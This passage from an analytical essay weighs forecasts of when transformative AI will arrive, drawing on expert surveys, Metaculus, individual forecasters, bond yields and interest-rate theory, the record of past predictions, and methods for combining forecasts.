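The whole panel may still be slow to update its forecasts. When the wave opened, the longest tasks on which AI succeeded 80% of the time took people 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the wave closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

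### Metaculus

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus and change their forecast at any time, so its numbers can change faster than a survey's. In late October 2025, its median forecast for the first general AI system was June 2033, with a more than 75% chance of one before 2047. By late July 2026, when about 1,900 people had taken part, the median was October 2032.

The forecast date moved eight months earlier over nine months, so the expected wait fell from more than seven and a half years to just over six. This is a modest change for a period in which AI advanced so much, and choosing a different test changes the date far more. In July, the median forecast for what Metaculus calls "weakly general AI", which has to meet easier conditions, was August 2028.

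Even the harder of the two questions is about passing a fixed set of tests. Users may expect a system to pass those tests before it changes the economy, so a forecast of transformative AI based on their distribution should allow for some delay.

### Individual forecasters

People who have worked on the question for years sometimes publish their own probability distributions for when transformative AI will arrive. Each reflects one person's view, so there are no conflicting answers to combine. The distributions differ less in their medians than in the probability assigned to late arrival.

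Toby Ord's 80% interval of 3 to 100 years leaves 10% on each side, so he gives a 10% chance of arrival by about 2029 and a 10% chance of arrival after about 2126 or never. His median of 2038 is nine years after the first date and 88 years before the second. Because of this long tail, the earlier conversion put his probability of no arrival within seventy years at 17–24%, even though he thinks arrival within twenty years is more likely than not.

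Around the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that matches top human experts was 2030, and he gave a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. Interpolating between these forecasts and excluding arrival in 2026 gives an 84–88% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. The remaining 12–16% is split between arrival in the following fifty years and no arrival by then, with at most about 7% for no arrival. His median has since moved to 2028, which should raise the chance of arrival within twenty years.

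The medians of Ord's and Kokotajlo's forecasts are only eight years apart, but Ord's probability of arrival after 2046 is about three times Kokotajlo's. The case for slow work, such as building up a field of researchers, is therefore much stronger under Ord's forecast.

Scott Alexander's forecast lies between them, with a median of 2034 and a 25% probability after 2045. In *My AI Opinions*, he attributes that 25% to the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything", a general suspicion that dramatic things seldom happen, and respect for thoughtful people who expect AI to be a normal technology. He doesn't describe any particular obstacle that would take until the 2060s to overcome.

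A forecaster who doubts the whole approach should mostly move probability to no arrival. Suppose Alexander's arguments, if right, would put 95% on arrival by the end of 2046 and 5% on the later period. If they are wrong, suppose the best remaining guide is Davidson's central prior, which puts about 6% on arrival by the end of 2046, 10% on the later period and 84% on no arrival. A 79% chance that the arguments are right then reproduces Alexander's 76% for arrival by the end of 2046, and leaves only 6% for the later period and 18% for no arrival. A forecaster who instead expects a specific delay, such as slower growth in computing power, should mostly move probability to the later period.

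### Who takes part

The people in these groups all chose to answer, and many had already chosen to work on AI. Someone who thought AGI was centuries away would be less likely to enter the field or to answer Metaculus's questions about it. This probably makes most of the forecasts earlier than those of equally well-informed people in general, but nobody has a good way to measure by how much.

The AI Impacts survey's sampling within the field, however, may bias its forecasts towards later dates. Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because the companies now publish less at the venues where the survey finds its participants. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 leading researchers from such companies and from universities in August and September 2025, and found the academics more sceptical that AI could speed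 up its own development and produce explosive growth. If that holds for researchers in general, a survey with too few company staff will give later dates than a representative one would.

It is less clear that the company staff are the better forecasters. They see new systems months before anyone else and know what their employers plan to build, which is a reason to give their view more weight. But they also chose to join companies whose purpose is to build AGI, and many would profit if it came soon, which is a reason to give it less. Interviews with 25 people can't show how much of their view comes from inside knowledge and how much from bias.

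Non-response could also affect the results, because 85% of the researchers invited didn't take part. If they would on average have put the probability for the next twenty years ten points lower than those who replied, the figure for all researchers would be 8.5 points below the published one. AI Impacts has checked for such differences, mainly because critics suspected that people worried about AI were more likely to answer. The evidence against a large effect is fairly good. The invitation didn't mention risk, 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, and only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines.

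Most of these checks concern the survey's question about human extinction, but one is about dates. Researchers who did their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and they were only 84% as likely to reply as the average person invited. If a third of all the researchers belonged to this group, correcting for their lower response rate would make the forecast date only about half a year earlier, which is far less than the effect of the form of the question.

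The October 2026 poll of 103 researchers reported by Playtech found that 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% within three to five. Only 4% thought it could never be built. These dates are far earlier than those in any AI Impacts survey, partly because the poll used an easier definition of AGI and was more recent. But 52% of respondents thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must believe both that a breakthrough is needed and that AGI is here or at most five years away. With so few respondents and little information about how they came to take part, the poll is weak evidence that researchers' expected dates for AGI have changed since December 2024.

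Published individual forecasts are probably the most selective of all. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks fifteen forecasters and forecasting groups, among them Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, on a chart that ends in 2046. Its author looked for people who had published precise forecasts more than once, to show how their views changed. People who expect AI to take a century have little reason to publish a new date every year. The experts in LEAP gave the later period more probability than the earlier one, but a reader who sees only such a chart could conclude that informed opinion has ruled the later period out.

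## What long-term interest rates imply

Investors also make forecasts, though few publish them. Someone who buys a thirty-year government bond gives up money now for money in thirty years, and whether that is a good deal depends on what happens in between. Most bond buyers did not start forecasting because of an interest in AI, and they lose money if they are wrong.

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that long-term real interest rates reflect investors' expectations about transformative AI, and that investors were sceptical. The real interest rate is what lenders earn after inflation, and it can be read almost directly from inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders independently made a similar argument from interest rates and asset prices.

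### Why real rates should rise before arrival

People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save, because extra money will matter less to them later. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save for the years after that. Either expectation makes people want to lend less and borrow more, which raises real interest rates. Long-term rates should rise as soon as investors expect transformative AI to arrive before a bond matures, even if that is decades away.

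The standard formula is

r = ρ + θg + δ

where r is the real interest rate and g is the yearly growth of consumption. Time preference, ρ, is how much people prefer having something now to having it a year later. The aversion to unequal consumption over time, θ, sets how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If θ is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. The last term, δ, is the yearly risk of extinction.

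With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and no risk of extinction, 2% growth gives a real rate of 3%. If everyone were certain of 30% growth, the real rate would be 31%. Real rates never went above 5% in the data Chow and colleagues used.

### What a 10% chance adds

Suppose investors see a 10% chance that growth jumps from 2% to 30% during the life of a thirty-year bond. Putting the average growth rate of 4.8% into the formula would raise the predicted interest rate by 2.8 points. This increase is about eight times too large, because the formula applies only when people know the growth rate in advance.

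The correct method is to calculate what a dollar paid in thirty years is worth today in each case, then average the two values. After thirty years of 2% growth, people are 1.81 times as rich, so with θ = 1 the dollar is worth 55.2 cents, before allowing for time preference. If growth jumps to 30% after fifteen years, they are 69 times as rich and the dollar is worth about 1.5 cents. With a 10% chance of that jump, the average is 0.9 × 55.2 + 0.1 × 1.5, or 49.8 cents, so the bond loses almost 10% of its price. Spread over thirty years, that raises the yearly rate by about 0.35 percentage points, from 3.02% to 3.37%.

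Extinction would make the dollar worth nothing instead of 1.5 cents, which hardly changes the result. A yearly chance of transformative AI therefore works much like δ in the formula. A 1% chance each year adds a little less than one percentage point to the rate, because AI that arrives just before the bond matures has not had time to make people rich.

Chow and colleagues' model has the same structure. They assumed that AI, if it arrives, has a 15% chance of causing extinction and otherwise brings 30% growth. The first five rows below are their results. The others apply their growth assumption to forecasts discussed earlier, as if AGI would bring that growth at once.

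| Forecast | Counted from | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 2023 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 2023 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's 2022 revision, smoothed) | 2023 | 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 2023 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 2023 | 13 points |
| Davidson's calendar-year prior (5% soon) | End of 2026 | 0.2 points |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts (33% soon) | End of 2026 | 1.7 points |
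| Ord (54–60% soon) | End of 2026 | About 3 points |
| Kokotajlo (84–88% soon) | End of 2026 | About 9 points |

The 10% row gives more than 0.35 points because that forecast reaches 10% after twenty years and about 15% by the time the bond matures.

### Evidence that rates follow expected growth

Chow and colleagues compared real rates with later growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, using data that begin between 1985 and 1999. When rates were higher, growth over the next ten to twenty years tended to be faster. The periods overlap and the four economies tend to grow together, so there are far fewer independent observations than there appear to be in the charts.

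*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), a preliminary paper by the same three authors, used professional forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries. When expected ten-year growth rose by one percentage point, the real rate rose by 0.2 to 1 point, about half a point on average. Changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the variation in real rate changes.

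A slope of one half suggests that θ is about 0.5, but this matters little for transformative AI. In the worked example, it lowers the rise from 0.35 points to about 0.3, because people who are 69 times as rich have little use for another dollar at either value of θ. The larger weakness is that none of these forecasters expected close to 30% growth, so the data cannot show how rates would respond to it.

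The evidence on how extinction risk affects interest rates is indirect. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about sixty years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both results fit the theory, but they concern individual life expectancy, and nobody has measured how a risk to everyone affects interest rates.

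### The rate without AI

The American 30-year real interest rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, up from below zero that March. Using Cotra's forecast, the model predicted a rate of 5.9%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors thought transformative AI very unlikely within ten years and not particularly likely within thirty to fifty.

The first conclusion is much better supported than the second. Assuming no chance of transformative AI, the model predicted a real interest rate of 2.8%, which was already 1.2 points too high. A yearly chance of transformative AI of about 1.2%, or roughly 30% over thirty years, would change the predicted rate by as much as that error. The real rate also rose by two points during 2022. The authors attribute this to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy, surely correctly, but a reader who took the rise as evidence about AI would have raised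 the probability of transformative AI in the next twenty years from zero to more than a third.

Inferring a forecast from today's yield requires an estimate of what the yield would be without the prospect of transformative AI. Suppose a thirty-year inflation-linked bond yields 2.5%. If it would yield 2.5% anyway, the yield implies no chance of transformative AI. If it would otherwise yield 1.5%, the extra percentage point implies a yearly chance of about 1%, or 18% within twenty years. If it would otherwise yield 0.5%, the chance within twenty years is about 33%. Economists cannot observe what the yield would otherwise be, and their estimates can easily differ by a percentage point.

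AI also affects interest rates in ways unrelated to a future transformation. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, explains that heavy investment in data centres pushes rates up, though lower investment in housing is offsetting this for now. Spending by people whose wealth has grown also pushes rates up. A higher real rate in 2026 could therefore simply reflect companies' borrowing to build data centres. Even so, Halperin still saw a need to explain why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth were not yet showing up in interest rates, and he discusses the reasons in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March.

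### Bond yields around model releases

Studying how yields change when news about AI arrives does not require knowing what yields would be without AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, updated July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

Yields fell, which is the opposite of what the formula predicts. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and lasted at least six weeks after the release. Andrews and Farboodi then used Metaculus forecasts to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The median forecast date for general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated in the 17 releases with good news and was not statistically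 significant in the other 13.

To check whether chance could explain the pattern, they drew random dates from the same years 5,000 times and repeated the analysis. Across all releases, the fall was significant in the window of 15 trading days on either side of a release (p = 0.039, after correcting for the number of bonds tested) but not in the 30-day window (p = 0.13). For the 17 releases with good news, it was significant in both windows. A second test, which shifted the yields in time instead of drawing new dates, gave weaker results. The findings hold when any one release is removed, but they are suggestive at best because so many windows overlap within three years.

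In a simple version of the theory, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.05 points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited plenty, by 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the fall in the yearly chance adds up to 2.9 points. That is hard to believe, because the low rates of 2022 imply that the chance was unlikely to have been as high as 2.9% before the fall. Something the simple theory leaves out is probably lowering yields.

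One possible explanation is that AI could speed up growth, raise tax revenue and make government debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this, since the cost of insuring against an American default showed no strong pattern around the releases. The investment firm PIMCO attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields to a lower term premium, the extra return that investors want for holding long bonds. If that is right, about half of the fall reflects demand for long-term safety rather than lower expected interest rates.

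The effect of a model's release on yields may also depend on whether the model is open, meaning that anyone can download and run it. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fall after releases of closed models but rise after releases of open ones. Andrews and Farboodi's main sample contains only labs whose leading models are closed, so the total effect of AI news on yields may be smaller than they report.

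### Whether bondholders expect to gain

The formula treats everyone as one average person who shares in the growth. If the gains went mainly to people who own AI companies, other savers might expect lower wages and buy more bonds as protection. Caleb Maresca built a model of this kind. In his results, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe real rate falls to nearly zero.

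This can easily hide a forecast, as a small change to the worked example shows. Investors still see a 10% chance that bondholders become 69 times as rich, but they now also see a 10% chance that AI transforms the economy and leaves bondholders half as rich as they would have been without it. In that second case, a dollar is worth twice as much to them. The second possibility raises the bond's price by 10% and the first lowers it by almost 10%, so the interest rate barely changes. Investors give transformative AI a 20% chance, but someone who applied the formula to the bond's yield would conclude that they give it none.

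Chow and colleagues reply that investors influence asset prices roughly in proportion to their wealth, so the people who get rich would dominate. They also doubt that the whole economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone. The reply is reasonable for the long run but weaker for the years around the arrival of transformative AI, when jobs could disappear before the benefits spread. The reply also depends on the future winners setting the price of safe bonds, and they may prefer to own shares.

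Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Interest rates depend on how much people will value an extra dollar. Chow and colleagues accept that if AI keeps inventing new things worth buying, such as longer lives, a dollar could stay valuable however rich people become. Fast growth would then leave rates unchanged, though a risk of extinction would still raise them.

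### Whether informed traders can correct the price

Most bond investors have probably never estimated when transformative AI will arrive. Chow and colleagues answer that prices can reflect knowledge that few people have. In 1954, the economist Armen Alchian saw that the shares of lithium producers had risen by 461% and worked out that lithium was the material in secret hydrogen bomb tests. But buyers of those shares could sell them at a profit and enjoy the money, which may not be possible with a bet on transformative AI.

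The obvious bet is to borrow long-term bonds, sell them and buy them back after rates have risen. If real rates rose by three points, a fund of bonds with an average duration of twenty years would lose about 60% of its value, and the seller would gain that amount. The profit depends on other investors changing their minds before transformative AI arrives. If they change their minds only at the last moment, the seller collects when money has lost most of its value or everyone is dead. The seller also has to pay interest on the borrowed bonds. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2040, and thinks other investors will notice in 2038, has little reason to make the bet in 2026.

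Chow and colleagues point out that borrowing to spend now pays off even if other investors never come to share the borrower's view. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and can borrow $10 at no interest expects to repay only $5 on average. This is correct for the individual, but lenders limit how much anyone can borrow and charge most people far more than they charge governments, so a convinced minority could not raise the real rate by several percentage points this way. The rate mostly reflects what ordinary savers, pension funds and banks believe, so a low rate is only moderate evidence against a view that few of them hold.

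The reaction to model releases, if it is real, suggests that bond investors pay attention to AI. It does not show that they have considered transformative AI, since expectations of higher profits or lower inflation could also move yields.

### The years that bonds cover

A thirty-year bond bought at the end of 2026 matures at the end of 2056, so its price can reflect expectations about the first twenty years and the ten years after that. The price is a weak guide to those last ten years. A 2% yearly chance of transformative AI from 2047 to 2056, and none before, would raise the yield by only about 0.4 percentage points, because much of the growth would come too late to affect the bond.

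Transformative AI arriving in 2060 would have no effect on this bond, so we cannot use its yield to distinguish that outcome from no arrival at all. Longer bonds are rare. Britain sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond in 2021, at a real rate of −2.4%. Austria has a hundred-year bond, but it is not linked to inflation, so its yield also depends on the inflation investors expect over the century. Interest rates therefore cannot help to divide the remaining probability between the later period and no arrival.

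For the next twenty years, long-term interest rates are most useful as a check on very high probabilities of transformative AI. If most savers shared Kokotajlo's forecast, and expected AI to make them rich or kill them, rates would be nine points higher than without AI. That difference would be obvious even if the estimate of the rate without AI were off by a point or two. The rates implied by the experts' 33% and Davidson's 5% are only 1.5 points apart, which is too close to tell from bond yields which forecast investors believe.

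## How earlier forecasts fared and how to combine present ones

Bond yields are evidence mainly against very high probabilities of early arrival, and the other methods leave a range from a few percent to almost 90% for the next twenty years. One way to judge these estimates is by how earlier forecasts turned out. Transformative AI has not arrived, so the only forecasts of its date that can be settled so far are those that have failed. Forecasts of smaller steps, such as test scores and revenue, are easier to check.

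### Predictions from 1950 to 2012

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. They reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, but 34 of the 95 fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

Predictions that AI is "about twenty years" away may reflect bias, since that is near enough to make the work matter and too far away for anyone to check soon. They can also come from a constant yearly estimate: someone who gives AI a 3.4% chance of arriving each year will always put the median date twenty years away. But at that rate, the chance of getting from 1956 to 2012 without AI was only one in seven, so that person should have lowered the yearly estimate. Because the predictions came from many different people, the pattern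 cannot show whether any of them failed to lower their estimates as the years passed without AI.

Another suspicion is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala rejected this idea after looking at the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. Of these, 12 (22%) put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death, compared with about 17% expected by chance if the gaps were spread evenly over thirty years on either side.

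They also reported that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, but that result came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a spreadsheet column. It recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, and they took it to record whether the predictor was an expert. Ray Kurzweil, for one, was in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

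| Predictor | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The people trying to build AGI expected it soonest, though the groups are small. This fits the worry that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to enter the field.

Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and their time horizons were about as long as those of the rest. Armstrong and Sotala saw this as a warning about the newer predictions. The warning is weak, because a prediction could fail by 2012 only if it named an earlier year, so one that named 2080 could not be among the failures. Their better argument is that people learn to judge well when they repeatedly face similar problems and soon find out whether they were right, and nobody forecasting AGI has had that practice.

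The failures also cluster in time. Karnofsky cites an Open Philanthropy review that found optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial software for narrow tasks. The record gives good reason to distrust confident dates, but it does not show that experts have promised AGI in every decade.

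### Probabilities given in 2015, 2016 and 2021

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt wrote that "almost everyone agrees" AI is much more likely to come later than soon. After a discussion with colleagues, he collected eight of their estimates of the soon-to-later ratio. They ranged from 0.17 to 1.7, with a median of 0.22. That median implies at most an 18% chance of AI arriving in the twenty years to 2035, even if it is certain to arrive within the full seventy years. It is too early to tell whether that was too low.

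A year later, Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He was only moderately confident in this figure, but highly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%. Arrival by 2036 is ten times as probable on a 10% forecast as on a 1% forecast, but non-arrival would barely distinguish the two, because its probability is 90% on one and 99% on the other.

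Part of his reasoning has held up. He suspected that surveyed researchers were extrapolating from past progress and ignoring the people and money then entering the field, both of which have grown enormously since.

In 2021, Karnofsky estimated the chance that AI would be able to automate essentially all the work needed to speed up science and technology. He put it at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. His figure for 2036 had not changed since 2016, although five of the twenty years had passed, so the yearly chance it implied had risen from about 0.5% to 0.7%. Davidson's prior gives a similar chance for 2036, 8%, but only 13% for 2060. The evidence about AI had therefore raised Karnofsky's forecast far more for 2060 than for 2036.

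People can separately check each input to a forecast built from a model. Scott Alexander's review of Cotra's biological anchors, quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that she came close on spending and the price of computation. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. Over six years, that error compounds to a factor of about 150, or about nineteen years of progress at the rate she assumed. She had named algorithms as the input she was least sure of.

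### Forecasts of test scores and revenue

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares 421 people's forecasts with results at the end of 2025. Most respondents came through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030.

| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
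| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

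Scores on OSWorld and Cybench exceeded the median forecast. Revenue was almost twice as high as expected, partly because the forecasters started from a figure that was a few months out of date. The low revenue forecast is still striking, because these forecasters expected faster progress than almost anyone.

SWE-bench, the one benchmark on which forecasters overestimated AI performance, may have been faulty. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly would therefore score only about 84%, less than the median forecast.

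A wrong forecast of a test score shows that someone misjudged the pace of progress on that test, usually by months. It changes the odds of early arrival only if people who expect early arrival predicted a different score from people who expect late arrival. Suppose those who expect early arrival gave a result a 60% chance, those who expect late arrival gave it 50%, and it happened. Someone undecided between the two views should then raise their probability of early arrival from 50% to about 55%.

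In the survey, people who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better than the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect AI to arrive late and still predict fast progress on tests if they think the tests measure little of what matters. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree in roughly this way. RE-Bench, for example, has seven tidy problems with quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

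### The grading of *AI 2027*

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the speed in the scenario. The figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Across the fifteen individual predictions, the mean pace is 75% and the median is 84%, but seven of them are about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Averaging within each category first gives 58–66%.

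The scenario predicted faster growth than occurred in coding test scores, company valuations and AI's effect on the speed of research. Its forecast for the top SWE-bench score by mid-2025 was 85%, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, was slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Progress on METR's time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the scenario's model, but 0.66 times as fast as on the erroneous graph published with the scenario.

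In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90%. The new grading left out some old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that AI had caught up. The scenario's largest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion. It also had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently had not happened. The graders had also written the scenario, and another choice of predictions would give a different percentage.

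In the scenario, AI takes over coding at about the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year, 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, these steps would take 32 and 51 months, putting them in late 2027 and mid-2029. Slower growth in computing power and staff would move them to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

This makes almost no difference to the probability of arrival within twenty years. For the last step to come after 2046, progress would have to average about an eighth of the predicted speed. Someone who expects late arrival must think the later steps will not follow from the earlier ones as the scenario assumes, and the results from 2025 cannot test that assumption.

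The scenario was also not quite a median forecast. Lifland explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. Ord writes in his Forethought essay that, by the time of writing, Kokotajlo thought 2027 somewhat early. Ord expects many people to call the forecast discredited anyway if 2027 passes without incident, because news reports presented it as a sharp prediction.

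Other detailed forecasts have a mixed record. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the years to 2026 was mostly right but dated two events too late. AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025, and the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, not 2024. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay, predicted AGI by 2027. The 2026 forum post *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade.

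Anthropic expected "powerful AI" by early 2027, so its forecast will be due very soon. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the probability of that outcome at about 6%. Non-arrival would be about three times as probable under this forecast as under a forecast of 70%. It would therefore be meaningful evidence against a forecaster who had given 70%, but it would have little bearing on arrival by 2046.

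### Present forecasts in one table

The forecasts below are counted from the end of 2026, and ≈ marks values that depend on interpolation.

| Source | Date | Test for arrival | Soon | Later | No arrival | Soon-to-later ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's seven remaining dates | 1998 | A new, faster mode of growth | 14% | 57% | 29% | 0.25 |
| Rate per doubling of world output | Data to 2019 | Any transformation like farming or industry | 13% | 25% | 62% | 0.51 |
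| Biological anchors | 2020 | Transformative AI | ≈36% | ≈38% | ≈26% | 0.95 |
| Davidson's central prior | 2021 | AGI at no more than human cost | ≈6% | ≈10% | ≈84% | 0.66 |
| Karnofsky | 2021 | AI that automates scientific progress | ≈24% | ≈40% | ≈36% | 0.61 |
| Cotra's revision | 2022 | Transformative AI | ≈52% | ≈28% | ≈20% | 1.9 |
| Davidson's takeoff model | 2023 | Full automation of the economy | ≈52% | ≈35% | ≈12% | 1.5 |
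| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 2023 | Nearly all valuable work at human cost or less | ≈3% | ≈36% | ≈62% | 0.07 |
| AI Impacts survey, tasks | 2023 | HLMI | ≈44% | ≈27% | ≈29% | 1.6 |
| AI Impacts survey, occupations | 2023 | FAOL | ≈15% | ≈27% | ≈58% | 0.54 |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | A system that passes a fixed set of tests | Over 75% | Not known | Not known | Over 3 |
| Kokotajlo | End of 2025 | AI that matches top experts | ≈84–88% | ≈5–16% | ≈0–7% | 5 or more |
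| Ord | 2026 | AI able to take over, or a doubled rate of progress | ≈54–60% | ≈23% | ≈17–24% | About 2.5 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | ≈33% | ≈45% | ≈22% | 0.73 |

(Some rows miss 100% because of rounding.)

Karnofsky said "more than" 10% for 2036, so his figure for the soon period is probably a little low. Interest rates have no row because we can't use any bond market to distinguish arrival in the later period from no arrival in either period.

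Cotton-Barratt's statement that almost everyone thinks later arrival much more likely is no longer true. Six of the fourteen rows have a ratio above 1, and all six date from 2022 or after. The most recent survey of a broad expert panel still gives the later period a higher probability, but by only 12 percentage points.

### Averaging medians, probabilities and odds

Averaging these rows would mix different events, so a reader first has to choose which event counts as arrival. Even for a single event, the result depends on which quantity one averages. For example, one forecaster might give transformative AI a 10% chance each year, which puts the median in 2033, while another gives it a 1% chance each year, which puts the median in 2095.

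| | Soon | Later | No arrival | Soon-to-later ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 88% | 12% | 0.1% | 7.3 |
| 1% a year | 18% | 32% | 49% | 0.56 |
| Constant yearly chance with the average median | 31% | 42% | 28% | 0.74 |
| Average of probabilities | 53% | 22% | 25% | 2.4 |
| Average of odds | 56% | 42% | 2% | 1.3 |

If each forecaster has an even chance of being right, the combined median is 2044, so transformative AI is more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2046. Averaging the two medians instead gives 2064, well into the later period. That date is a poor compromise because both forecasters think arrival around then is less likely than arrival in the next few years.

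Averaging two forecasters' probabilities for every date is the same as mixing their whole distributions, which means picking a forecaster at random and then drawing a date from that forecaster's distribution. The forecasters can have different weights, and the weights change as years pass without arrival. After ten such years, the first forecaster's weight has fallen from 50% to 28%, and the combined yearly chance has fallen from 5.5% to 3.5%. The AI Futures Project uses a weighted mixture to combine its forecasts based on coding uplift, revenue and time horizons.

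The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), where p is its probability. Two forecasts can be combined by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which is the square root of their product. For arrival by 2046, the odds are 7.2 and 0.22, which combine to 1.27, or a probability of 56%. For arrival by 2096, they are about 1,600 and 1, which combine to 40, or 98%. The second forecaster's 50% barely lowers the 2096 result because the first forecaster is almost certain of arrival by then.

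Averaging odds makes sense if extreme probabilities reflect real knowledge. In a seventy-year forecast, they more often come from extrapolating a simple curve too far, so averaging probabilities is safer. The result of averaging odds also depends on how the outcomes are grouped. Averaging the odds of each of the three outcomes directly, then scaling the results to add up to 100%, gives 65% for transformative AI within twenty years, 32% for the fifty years after that, and 3% for not at all in that time.

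### Sources that share evidence

If two forecasters both say 80%, the combined forecast could be 80% or 94%, depending on whether they saw the same evidence. If both started from even odds and then saw independent evidence, each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 4, so together they give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. If both saw the same evidence, the combined forecast stays at 80%.

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose n forecasts are equally accurate and r is the correlation between their errors. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

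n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasts. With r at 0.5, ten forecasts are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two.

AI forecasts often rely on the same evidence. Cotra's projection and Davidson's prior based on computing power both used the same OpenAI study of an image-recognition test, which turned out to be a poor guide to progress in leading models. Many recent forecasters rely on METR's time horizons. Some also adopt each other's judgements. Kokotajlo read the data as showing a doubling time of about three and a half months for coding uplift, but he used five months, partly out of respect for the views of Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. This may well have improved his estimate, but it makes his agreement with them weaker evidence.

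It is therefore sensible to count bodies of evidence rather than forecasters. Ten people who extrapolate the same chart deserve little more weight than one. A survey, a growth model and a prior based on failed research can each add something, even when their authors are less well known.

### How broad a forecast should be

Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts should lead everyone to a broad distribution. Someone confident of a narrow range of years must think it very unlikely that equally informed people see the matter more clearly, although they presumably do about half the time. These experts also come from different fields, and nobody is in a good position to judge all of their evidence.

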